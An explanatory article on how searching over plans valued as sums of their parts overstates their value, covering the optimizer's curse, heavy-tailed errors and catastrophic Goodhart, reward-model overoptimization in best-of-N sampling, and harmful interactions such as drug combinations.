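# How plan search exploits errors when plans are valued by their parts

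## What it means to value a plan by its parts

A plan is a set of choices that have to work together, such as the stops on a journey or the drugs in a treatment. There are usually too many possible plans to judge each one separately, so people and computer programs often give each part its own value, add up the values, and choose the plan with the highest total. This method is fast and often good enough, but the highest total tends to overstate the plan's value, and the chosen plan is sometimes worse than plans with lower totals.

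A traveller is planning a day trip with three *slots* to fill (morning, lunch and afternoon). Each slot has three options, and the option chosen for it becomes a *part* of the plan. After reading some reviews, the traveller gives each option points for how enjoyable they expect it to be.

| Slot | Options and estimated points |
|---|---|
| Morning | boat tour 8, castle 7, museum 6 |
| Lunch | restaurant 8, market 6, picnic 5 |
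| Afternoon | hill walk 7, swim 6, gallery 5 |

The *evaluator* is whatever produces such numbers. Here it is a person with a guidebook, but it could also be a formula or a trained model. A plan's *additive estimate* is the sum of its three numbers. The plan with the boat tour, restaurant and hill walk has the highest additive estimate, 8 + 8 + 7 = 23.

Suppose the boat tour turns out to be worth only 6, because the reviewers went on calm days. The *estimation error* is the estimated value minus the true value, here 8 − 6 = +2. The restaurant and the hill are each as good as their reviews, but climbing after a three-course lunch is unpleasant, so the two together are worth 3 points less than they would be on separate days. An *interaction* is the difference between the value of parts together and the sum of their separate values, here −3. The trip is therefore worth 6 + 8 + 7 − 3 = 18. If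 the other eight estimates were right and nothing else interacts, the best of the 27 possible days was castle, restaurant and swim, worth 21. The traveller didn't choose it because its estimate, also 21, was lower than the estimate of 23 for the boat tour, restaurant and hill.

Interactions can be positive too. Sadallah (2026), in *Exploration Space Theory*, gives the example of a food market that makes a later tour of the city's artisanal producers more meaningful. Most trip-planning software cannot represent this. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on route planning, describes the standard formal problem, the orienteering problem, in which each sight has a score and the goal is the highest total within a travel budget. Sadallah points out that even a version with scores fitted to the traveller's interests assumes that no sight's appeal depends on having seen another. Some later versions cap the number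 of sights from one category, but a fourth museum allowed under the cap still counts for its full score.

### Why planners add

A traveller could go through 27 days by hand, but k slots with m options each make m^k plans. Ten slots with ten options each make 10^10 plans, which would take more than three hundred years to judge at one plan per second. The same problem has only k × m = 100 parts to value.

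Adding also makes the search easy. If a plan's estimate is a plain sum, changing lunch changes only the lunch term, so the best lunch is the same whatever happens in the morning. The planner can therefore pick the top option in each slot separately. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026), a paper on coordinating many software agents, states as a theorem that the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima, and that the computation needed grows with the sum of the option counts, not with their product.

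When true values do not add exactly, the same paper bounds the resulting loss. For a single decision, this means that if no plan's additive estimate is off by more than ε, the chosen plan falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. The worst case occurs when the chosen plan is overvalued by ε and the best plan is undervalued by ε. A shared limit, such as a travel budget, is a separate complication. The scores still add, but spending more in the morning leaves less for the afternoon, so taking the top option in each slot may exceed the budget.

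In robot control, valuing actions by their parts can greatly reduce the number of values needed. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) studies simulated bodies that need a setting for every action dimension at every moment. The four-legged walker has 12 dimensions with up to nine levels each, which makes about 282 billion joint actions but only 108 separate levels to value. The program scores each dimension separately and averages the scores, which ranks actions just as a sum would. According to the paper, choosing each dimension separately is exact when the dimensions are independent and approximate otherwise. The legs of a walking body are hardly independent, but the method still had the highest average return of those compared on four of eight control tasks, and came within 1.1% of the best on three others.

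Scarce data is another reason to add up the values of a plan's parts. In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) learned the value of treatment combinations from patient records in which many combinations hardly occur. A program that values each combination separately learns very little about the rare ones, whereas one that adds can use every patient who received a given drug, whatever else that patient received. By their count, a problem with ten choices of ten options each needs 91 free numbers for each patient state instead of ten billion. (It is 91 rather than 100 because adding a point to every lunch and taking one from every morning changes no total.) Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* that existing methods resort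 to sums of this kind when there are too many combinations to list.

### Noise and missing interactions

Write v for the true value of a part on its own and v̂ for its estimate. Then, for a plan with k slots:

plan value = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k + interactions

additive estimate = v̂₁ + v̂₂ + … + v̂_k

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives the error in the total:

error = (sum of the parts' estimation errors) − interactions

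For the day trip this is 2 − (−3) = 5, which is the distance from 18 to 23.

More data about each part reduces the noise in its estimate but doesn't reveal missing interactions between parts. More reviews of the boat tour would move its estimate toward 6, but reviews that rate the restaurant and the hill separately would not show that the two clash, however many there were.

Tang and colleagues measured the difference on a simulator of patients with sepsis. The simulator had three treatments that could each be on or off: antibiotics, mechanical ventilation, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure in the simulator, so a sum of separate effects cannot be exact. When the training records came from randomly chosen treatments and covered fewer than 5,000 simulated patient episodes, the additive method still produced better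 treatment policies than a method that valued all eight combinations separately. With more records, the separate method caught up and eventually did better, because the additional data reduced noise but not the error from leaving out interactions.

Leaving out an interaction does not always lead to the wrong choice. In a smaller example from the same paper, two actions each add 1 when taken alone. An additive fit still ranks the best combination first as long as the interaction is no lower than −1. If the interaction is −1.5, the pair is worth 0.5, less than either action alone, but the fit still ranks the pair first. Tang and colleagues advise against the method when the combined effect runs counter to the separate effects, as with two drugs that each raise blood pressure but together lower it.

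The error can also make plans whose parts overlap a lot look worse than they are. Some planning programs estimate the cost of reaching several goals by adding up the cost of each. *The FF Planning System* (2011) gives a small example with two goals that share a preparatory step. Each goal takes two actions, so the sum is four, but a real plan needs only three because it does the shared step once. According to *Subgoaling Relaxation-based Heuristics for Numeric Planning with Infinite Actions* (2025), this double counting makes the sum systematically overestimate real plan costs, though it remains a valuable guide for the search.

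### The optimizer's curse

Noise causes problems even when a plan's parts don't interact and the estimates of their value are unbiased. An estimate is *unbiased* if it would average out to the true value over many repetitions. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when a planner picks the option with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They named this effect the *optimizer's curse*.

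In a simple example, three options all have a true value of zero. Each option's estimated value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

If two options are both worth zero and each is estimated at +1 or −1 with equal chance, there are four equally likely pairs of estimates. Three of them contain at least one +1, so the higher estimate averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. This is above the true value of zero, even though each estimate is unbiased.

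The general proof takes only a few lines. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) defines C as the option with the highest estimate and B as the option that is truly best.

- C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and C's true value is at most B's.
- So C's estimation error is at least as large as B's, every time.
- B's error averages zero, because B is the same option however the estimates fall. C's error therefore averages zero or more.

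An unbiased estimate is correct on average for an option specified in advance. But C is chosen only after the estimates are made, and it can be chosen because of an error in its favor.

The overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. For options of equal value, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The web essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook that puts it at around 2 with thirty. A planner who fills many slots picks the option with the highest estimate for each one, so the overestimates add up.

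Equal options are the worst case, because then only the errors determine which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006) also tried three options whose true values are a fixed gap apart, but the paper's figures for the overestimate in that case were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in a correction after a reader, Tim Nieman, spotted the problem.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Overestimate as printed in 2006 | Corrected overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
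|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The correction attributes the old numbers to an unspecified error in the simulation model. They are consistent with comparing the winning estimate to the value of the best option instead of the option actually picked. At a gap of 2.0, the winning estimate averages about 2.05 and the best option is worth 2, so this comparison gives a shortfall of 0.05. But the planner picks the best option only 92% of the time, so the value received averages about 1.84 and the actual shortfall is 0.21. The old table still circulates, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduced it twelve years after the correction. Anyone who relies on it will think the curse nearly vanishes once options differ by a couple of standard deviations, when about a quarter of it remains.

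A forecast can be too high even when the choice based on it is good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, treats the overestimate and the loss from picking the wrong option as separate targets, and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision maker cares about. A July 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also called *The optimizer's curse*, gives the example of a decision with several branches. If the decision maker picks the option with the higher estimated payoff in each branch and uses those same estimates to value the whole tree, the total is systematically too high, even though the picks may be as good as the available information allows.

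That reassurance holds best when all the estimates are about equally reliable. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among thirty charities ten thousand times. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50. The highest estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the charity with that estimate was in fact the best one slightly more than half the time. titotal then quadrupled the standard deviation of the errors for half of the charities, without changing the spread of their true effects. The highest estimate among these poorly measured charities exceeded the highest among the others 93% of the time, and when it did, the poorly measured charity was usually the worse of the two. Choosing only among the well-measured charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing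 the highest estimate overall. Smith and Winkler propose a milder remedy, which is to adjust each estimate toward a prior expectation before comparing the options.

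## How choosing the best-looking parts inflates the total

The *inflation* of a search is the expected estimation error of the plan it selects. A short formula gives the inflation in a simple case where the planner takes the highest estimate in every slot.

Suppose a plan has k slots with m options each, and all the options in a slot have the same true value. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The highest estimate in a slot then belongs to the option with the largest error. Write a(m) for the average of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution. Each chosen part has an average error of σ·a(m), so

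inflation = k · σ · a(m)

The value of a(m) comes from an integral:

a(m) = m ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The factor m is there because any of the m draws can be the largest. A draw at x is the largest if the other m − 1 all fall below it. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed the integral numerically and got 2.25 for 50 draws, 3.04 for 500 and 4.86 for a million. They advise against the popular shortcut √(2 log m), which is much too high for ordinary numbers of options. For ten options it gives 2.15, while the correct value is 1.54.

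With ten slots and ten options in each, the inflation is 10 × 1.54σ = 15.4σ. A plan picked at random also contains ten errors, but they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √10·σ = 3.16σ. The selected plan's expected total error is therefore 4.9 standard deviations above zero, a level that only about one random plan in 1.8 million reaches.

None of the ten parts has to look suspicious, because an error of 1.54σ is ordinary for the largest of ten. Together, the errors are unusual because nearly all of them are positive. The largest of ten errors is positive 1,023 times out of 1,024, so in 99% of such searches the planner overvalues every part of the chosen plan.

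| Slots, with ten options each | Possible plans | Inflation | Standard deviation of a random plan's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5σ | 1.0σ | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4.6σ | 1.7σ | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 15.4σ | 3.2σ | 4.9 |
| 30 | 10^30 | 46.2σ | 5.5σ | 8.4 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 153.9σ | 10.0σ | 15.4 |

The inflation grows in proportion to the number of slots, but a random plan's error grows only with the square root of that number. Adding options increases the inflation more slowly than adding slots does, so going from ten options per slot to fifty raises the inflation of a ten-slot plan only from 15.4σ to 22.5σ.

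A planner who knows that the estimates are noisy may subtract a safety margin from the total, but the usual margin is too small. Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, study organisations that choose projects by adding up their estimated values. These organisations often calculate a bad-case figure, which the portfolio's value should fall below only 5% of the time. The usual calculation ignores the fact that the portfolio was selected for its high estimate. In the ten-slot example, this calculation puts the bad case 1.645 × 3.16σ = 5.2σ below the estimated total. The true value is on average 15.4σ below that total, which is 10.2σ worse than the supposed bad case. Kettunen and Salo also find that a stricter risk limit can make the misjudgment worse, because it can lower the estimated risk by more than the actual risk.

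The inflation is largest when the options are equally good. If each of ten slots has three options whose true values are one σ apart, the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler imply an inflation of 5.4σ, and the planner picks the best option in all ten slots only 4% of the time. With gaps of 2σ, the inflation falls to 2.1σ, but the planner still picks the best option in all ten slots only 43% of the time.

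The exact sizes also depend on the errors being normal, but the general proof of the optimizer's curse does not.

### Cheap search and costly search

Adding up the values of parts does not inflate the winner's total more than scoring whole plans does, if both methods compare the same number of random plans and have errors of the same size. Suppose again that all the plans are equally good, and that an evaluator scores 100 of them as wholes, with independent errors that have the same standard deviation as the additive estimate's, 3.16σ. The winner's average error is then 3.16σ × a(100), or about 7.9σ. For an additive planner that considers only 100 random plans, the average error is slightly smaller, because some of the plans share parts and therefore share errors.

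Adding part values also inflates the total less when both planners consider all 10^10 plans. For large n, DasGupta and colleagues give a close approximation for the largest of n draws, Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.561/n), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. This puts the largest of 10^10 draws at about 6.45 standard deviations, so the whole-plan evaluator's inflation is about 20σ. The additive planner's is 15.4σ, because all ten billion of its totals are built from the same 100 errors.

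Adding up part estimates is no worse than judging whole plans when the errors and the amount of search are equal, but it lets a planner search far more plans with little effort. After 100 part estimates, the additive planner can find the highest of ten billion totals. An evaluator of whole plans would have to score about a million plans to reach the same inflation. At one estimate per second, the first takes under two minutes and the second almost twelve days. In practice, people who judge whole plans stop long before that, which limits the inflation.

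In *The Optimizer's Windfall*, Bei and Wu (2026) study the same bias in problems where the value lies entirely in how the choices combine. Their smallest example is a triangle, which could stand for three people who all know each other. An organiser wants to split them into two groups that separate as many pairs as possible. No split can separate more than two of the three pairs.

Suppose the organiser surveys each person with probability one half and sees only the pairs in which both people took part. Each pair has a one in four chance of appearing, so the organiser multiplies the count by four. For any split chosen in advance, this estimate is right on average. But if the organiser sees the survey and then picks the split that separates the most surveyed pairs, the estimate averages 2.5. Bei and Wu prove that in large, densely connected problems the average overestimate is at most proportional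 to one over the square root of the sample size.

So far all the options have been equally good, so the search had nothing to gain. If the parts' true values also vary, normally and with the same standard deviation σ as the errors, each part's estimate has a standard deviation of √2·σ. The chosen ten-slot plan's estimate is then 10 × 1.54 × 1.41σ = 21.8σ above an average plan's. On average, half of this is a real gain and half is error, because true values and errors vary equally.

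The plan is therefore really worth 10.9σ more than an average one. A planner with perfect information would have gained 15.4σ. Scoring 100 random whole plans with the same accuracy and picking the best would give an estimate about 11.2σ above average, of which 5.6σ would be real. The additive planner's overestimate is almost twice as large, but so is its plan's real gain over an average plan.

With these equal variances, the planner should also keep the ranking. If the best guess for every part is halfway between its average and its estimate, the options in each slot stay in the same order, and the plan with the highest total is still the best one that the data can identify.

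The real share can be much smaller than half. For normally distributed values, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give it as

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between the two. With b four times as large as a and no covariance, only a fifth of a high estimate is real. If the errors also tend to be higher for worse options, so that c = −a, the real share is zero and a high estimate is no evidence of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi limit their result to errors that vary less than the true values, which rules this out.

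### Unequal errors make the choice worse

The ranking stops being the best one when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose options A and B both come from a population whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner knows A well, so the error in A's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. B is new, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 2. The planner estimates A at 1.0 and B at 2.0.

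True values account for 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of the variance in estimates as reliable as A's, so the best guess for A is 0.8. For estimates as reliable as B's, the share is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, so the best guess for B is 0.4. A planner who compares raw estimates picks B, although the best guess for A is twice as high.

Over many such pairs, picking the higher raw estimate yields an average true value of 0.32, while picking the higher best guess yields 0.40 from the same data. A planner who fills ten such slots by raw estimates gets a plan that looks worth 10.0 but is worth 3.2, when a plan worth 4.0 was available. The poorly measured charities came out ahead in titotal's simulation for the same reason. Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo (2014), in *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates*, likewise found that modelling the uncertainty of the estimates raises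 the expected value of the selected portfolio and includes more of the truly best actions in it.

Choosing the best-looking options does more damage when the worst options have the noisiest estimates. This can happen in *best-of-N sampling*, where a language model writes N answers to a question, a second model scores them, and a program keeps the highest-scoring answer. This amounts to a plan with one slot and N options.

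*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out what happens if right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. At first more sampling helps. Eventually the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the highest-scoring right one, at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong. If right answers score one point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the formula gives about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it gives 7. The formula relies on the √(2 log n) shortcut, so it places the crossing too early. With accurate values for the largest of n draws, the crossings come at about 18,000 and 27. Either way, a modest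 change in spread turns a harmless problem into an immediate one.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated normally distributed errors that varied most where true value was lowest. In four of six such settings, the true value of the chosen candidate rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew to 512. In the worst setting, the final choice was worse than a random pick. An ordinary accuracy test might have missed the problem, since the scores in one of the failing settings still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83.

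### Plans of any length

Many plans have no fixed number of parts. A manager can add any number of features to a product, and a traveller can add another stop to a trip. Leaving a part out is also an option, and it is known to add exactly zero value. Deciding whether to include an optional part therefore means comparing a noisy estimate with an exact zero, which is a case of unequal errors.

Suppose a planner can choose from 100 optional parts, each truly worth −0.5σ, and its estimates of their values have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. It includes every part with a positive estimate. This requires an error above 0.5σ, which happens 31% of the time, so the plan includes about 31 parts. Their estimates average +0.64σ, which gives the plan an estimated value of about +19.8σ. Its true value is about −15.4σ, because each included part is still worth −0.5σ, and the best plan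 would have included none of them.

When the planner had to fill each slot from a fixed number of equally good options, the errors made the forecast wrong but did no harm. Here the errors also affect how much gets done. A planner who started with 1,000 such parts would lose ten times as much.

The result depends on the true values of the available parts. If these vary around −0.5σ with a standard deviation of σ, some parts are worth having, and the same rule of including every part with an estimate above zero produces a plan that looks worth 34.9σ but is truly worth 8.4σ. Including only parts with estimates above 0.5σ would raise the true value to 10.0σ.

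### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely far from their average. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are still rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. When errors are heavy-tailed, the option that wins a search can have almost no more true value than a random option.

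Suppose an option's estimate is 10 above average, and true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have the same distribution, a true value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 plus an error of 10, because two fairly large deviations are far more probable than one huge one. Now suppose instead that the density of the errors falls only as 1/x⁴ for large errors x. An error of 10 is then 1/16 as likely as an error of 5, while a true value of 0 is still about 270,000 times as likely as a true value of 5. A true value of 0 plus an error of 10 is therefore about 17,000 times as likely as an even split.

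Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider all options whose estimate exceeds a threshold, and raise that threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining options approaches the average of all options. If the errors are independent of true value and their tail falls faster than any exponential, as with normal errors, the average true value of the remaining options rises without limit, provided that true value has no ceiling.

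Gui and colleagues extend this to true values that have a ceiling, such as the correctness of an answer. With normal errors, more search moves the winner's true value toward the best possible value. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tail falls exactly exponentially, it levels off between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, so any gain is temporary and searching beyond the best amount lowers true value. Selecting so hard for an evaluator's score that true value stops rising or starts to fall is called *overoptimization*.

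A simple case shows how the true value of the chosen option can rise and then fall as the planner compares more options. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution and the estimates are exact, except that one in a hundred has an error that adds a random amount in the hundreds. If any estimates have this error, the planner picks one of those options, and its true value is about average. If none do, the planner picks the best option.

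| Options | Chance of no slip | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 82% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00 |

When a plan is valued by its parts, the danger comes from the number of options per slot, not the number of slots. Gui and colleagues show that the result of choosing the best of N depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of the scores. A planner with ten slots and ten options per slot may search ten billion plans, but it only picks the best of ten in each slot. If all ten slots were like the first row of the table, the chosen plan would still have 13.9 points of real value. If a program generated a thousand options for each slot, nearly all of that value would disappear. An evaluator that scores whole plans with heavy-tailed errors lacks this limit on selection, because every additional plan it scores takes the search further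 into the tail.

The decline comes sooner when the errors have heavier tails. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value began to fall before 512 candidates in every simulation. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Steady improvement up to some amount of search therefore doesn't show that more search is safe.

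*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-n selection avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart even for some heavy-tailed scores, those whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This only seems to contradict the argument above, because the bound is on the score, which can grow no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). The bound limits how far the estimate can exceed the true value, but doesn't stop the true value from returning to its average.

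Even light-tailed errors can stop higher scores from bringing higher true value if the errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are standard normal and the evaluator errs only on options with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a variance of 4. A high enough score threshold almost always selects one of these options. The paper says their average true value approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it approaches 1, because the options with higher true values clear the threshold more often. With either limit, true value stops improving however high the score.

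When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on true value, the options selected for high scores can be worse than average. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true values are never negative and average 1, and options with low true value tend to have larger errors. As the score rises without limit, the expected true value of the selected options falls to zero, the lowest possible value.

The evidence from actual evaluators is fairly reassuring about heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are learned models that score a language model's answers. The scores looked approximately normal in most of their tests and ambiguous in one. They note that earlier experiments nonetheless found overoptimization, and they suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true value. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on five kinds of task, using pools of 32 answers per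 question. True value rarely declined, and only in code generation. But results from pools of 32 answers are weak evidence about a search through thousands.

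## Effects that appear only when parts are combined

Perfect estimates of every part would remove the inflation described so far, but the plan's total could still be wrong because parts can duplicate or hinder one another. A plan can even be worse than doing nothing when every action in it is useful on its own. Harmful interactions mostly come from duplicated benefits, shared resources, thresholds, and actions that undo the preconditions of others.

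Substitutes provide the same benefit, so adding their values counts it more than once. Suppose catching an early flight is worth 100 points to a traveller who will certainly oversleep without help. A phone alarm and a hotel wake-up call each work 95% of the time, so each is worth 95 points. If they fail independently, at least one works 99.75% of the time, so the pair is worth 99.75 points. The additive estimate is 190, so the interaction is −90.25. Setting both does no harm, but the second adds only 4.75 points, which may not justify the effort or expense.

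Actions can also draw on the same limited resource. A student could do well in any one of five courses that each take 12 hours a week, but all five together would take 60 hours. A planner that tracks a resource, such as a travel budget, can rule out plans that exceed it. Planners rarely track attention, sleep or goodwill, so they give each course its full score even though a student taking all five would do worse in each.

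Some actions are harmless until they jointly cross a threshold. A 15-amp household circuit at 120 volts can carry up to 1,800 watts. It can run a 1,500-watt heater or a 1,200-watt hairdryer, but running both at once will trip the breaker. Testing each appliance separately doesn't reveal the problem, because they interact only when their combined load exceeds the limit.

Finally, one action can undo another's *precondition*, something that must be true for the action to work. Waxing a floor and moving the furniture back are both sensible, but moving the furniture back requires a dry floor. Changing the order solves this problem, but not a conflict between two medicines that a patient has to take during the same weeks.

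Pravastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, is safe for most people at normal doses partly because a transporter protein moves it out of the blood. A second drug that blocks the transporter removes this protection. Ciclosporin, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, raises the body's exposure to pravastatin about fourfold, according to *A Drug Safety Briefing (II) in Transplantation from Real-World Individual Pharmacotherapy Management*. *Personalized statin therapy* reports that combining pravastatin with the common antibiotic clarithromycin increases the likelihood of muscle damage, including rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can lead to kidney failure.

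Data on single drugs can miss effects that appear only when drugs are combined. Pravastatin taken with the antidepressant paroxetine may raise blood sugar, according to *Statins and Antidepressants* (2022). But *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose*, which analysed US adverse-event reports from 2004 to 2024, found no significant link between pravastatin and high blood sugar. Only 48 of the 4,660 reports with pravastatin as the main suspect involved high blood sugar.

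### Small interactions in long plans

Interactions that are too small to notice in any one pair can ruin a long plan. Suppose each action is worth +1 on its own and each pair of actions interacts at −0.1 on average. Each of k actions forms a pair with k − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are k(k−1)/2 pairs. The expected true total is therefore

k − 0.1 × k(k−1)/2

| Actions | Pairs | Additive estimate | True total |
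|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 21 | 210 | 21 | 0 |
| 30 | 435 | 30 | −13.5 |

The second action adds 0.9 to the total rather than 1, because it interacts with one other action. The eleventh adds nothing, and the thirtieth subtracts 1.9. The additive estimate still rises by 1 with each action, so a planner that relies on it will never stop adding actions.

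Testing a single pair would give a value of 1.9 instead of 2, a 5% shortfall that ordinary noise could easily hide. Weaker interactions cause the same problem in longer plans. If each action is worth v and each pair lowers the total by c, the total peaks at about v/c actions and returns to zero at 1 + 2v/c. With the interaction halved to −0.05, the total returns to zero at 41 actions instead of 21.

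The damage depends on the interactions being negative on average. If each pair's interaction were instead +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, independently of the others, most of the effects would cancel. A plan of thirty actions would be worth 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √435, or about 2.1.

### When search picks out bad combinations

If interactions are unrelated to the parts' estimates, then among plans of the same length, the chosen plan contains as much harmful interaction, on average, as a random one. In the example above, interactions cause problems for the search only because it prefers longer plans, which contain more pairs of parts. Selection makes interactions worse when the parts with high estimates are also the ones that interact badly with each other.

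Suppose a manager has ten slots to fill, with two options for each. The ordinary option is worth 1. The overtime option is worth 1.2 on its own, but each pair of overtime options reduces the plan's value by 0.2 because the same people get tired. The manager knows all the separate values exactly and chooses the plan with the highest sum. That plan uses overtime in every slot, for an estimated total of 12. It contains 45 overtime pairs, so its actual value is 12 − 9 = 3.

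A manager who tossed a coin for each slot would do much better. Each of the 45 pairs of slots would have a one in four chance of both being overtime, so the plan would have 11.25 overtime pairs on average and an expected value of 11 − 2.25 = 8.75. A plan with no overtime is worth 10, and the best plans, with one or two overtime options, are worth 10.2.

Now suppose that a quarter of all pairs each lower a plan's value by 0.2, but that these bad pairs have no connection with overtime. The plan with the highest estimate then contains 11.25 bad pairs on average, the same as a random plan. Its average value is 12 − 2.25 = 9.75, one point more than the random plan's. Random plans have the same amount of interaction in both cases, but the search quadruples it in the overtime case.

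Substitutes cause the same trouble when one problem makes many remedies look good. If patients at a clinic wait 20 minutes, the top five measures in a ranking by minutes saved may each cut the wait by 15. Adding their savings gives 75 minutes, although together they can save at most 20. Interactions also occur between correlated conditions in a database query, mutations in a protein and changes to a product, and the damage they do also depends partly on whether the search favours the parts that interact.

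### A limit on the loss

Here is a proof of the earlier guarantee that the loss is at most 2ε if every plan's additive estimate is within ε of its true value. Let V be a plan's true value and A its additive estimate. Let c be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan with the highest true value.

- V(b) ≤ A(b) + ε, because b is undervalued by at most ε.
- A(b) ≤ A(c), because c has the highest estimate.
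- A(c) ≤ V(c) + ε, because c is overvalued by at most ε.

Together these give V(b) ≤ V(c) + 2ε. *FARO* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for a program that picks an update rule separately for each of 117 blocks of a language model's parameters. The paper also proves that if the winner's estimate beats every rival's by more than 2ε, the winner is the best choice. It cautions that the bound is informative only when the effects between blocks are small, and that the proof does not guarantee this.

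In the two-action example from Tang and colleagues, each action is worth 1 alone, and an interaction of −1.5 makes the pair worth 0.5. Fitting the best sum to all four combinations gives 0.375 for doing neither, 0.625 for either action alone and 0.875 for both. The fit spreads the missing interaction evenly, so every value is off by 0.375, and the guarantee therefore allows a loss of up to 0.75. The fit rates the pair highest, and choosing it loses 0.5.

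If the interaction is −3, the same fit fails in the opposite direction. The pair is now worth −1, and the fitted values are 0.75 for neither action, 0.25 for either one and −0.25 for both. The planner does nothing, although either action alone would have been worth 1. When the data include bad combinations, an additive model can assign low values to the individual parts, which leads the planner to reject them all.

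The guarantee weakens as plans get longer, because ε can grow with the number of pairs. If each pair interacts by at most 0.1, the estimated value of a ten-part plan can be off by 4.5, so the chosen plan could be 9 points worse than the best. That is a large loss if the parts are worth 10 in total. At 30 parts, the possible loss is 87. The growth is slower if each part can interact with only a few others. If that limit is two, ε is at most 1 for ten parts and 3 for thirty.

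An error that is the same for every plan, however large, does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The loss is at most the error in the chosen plan minus the error in the best plan. This gives a tighter limit in the pairwise example when the planner can choose between a 10-action plan and a 30-action plan. The 30-action plan is overvalued by 43.5 and the 10-action plan by 4.5, so the loss is at most 39. The actual loss is 19, because the 10-action plan has a true value of 5.5 and the 30-action plan has a true value of −13.5.

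Errors also build up when a planner makes one decision after another. Tang and colleagues give a bound for a program that plans with an additive approximation of its environment. If the approximation gets each step's reward wrong by at most ε_r and the probabilities of what happens next wrong by at most ε_p in total, the loss is at most

2ε_r/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_p·R/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward in a step and γ is a discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, the factors multiplying ε_r and ε_p·R are 20 and 90. With γ = 0.99, which gives much more weight to the distant future, they are 200 and 9,900. Tang and colleagues call these bounds loose, so actual losses may be far smaller.

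### Additive values in treatment and control

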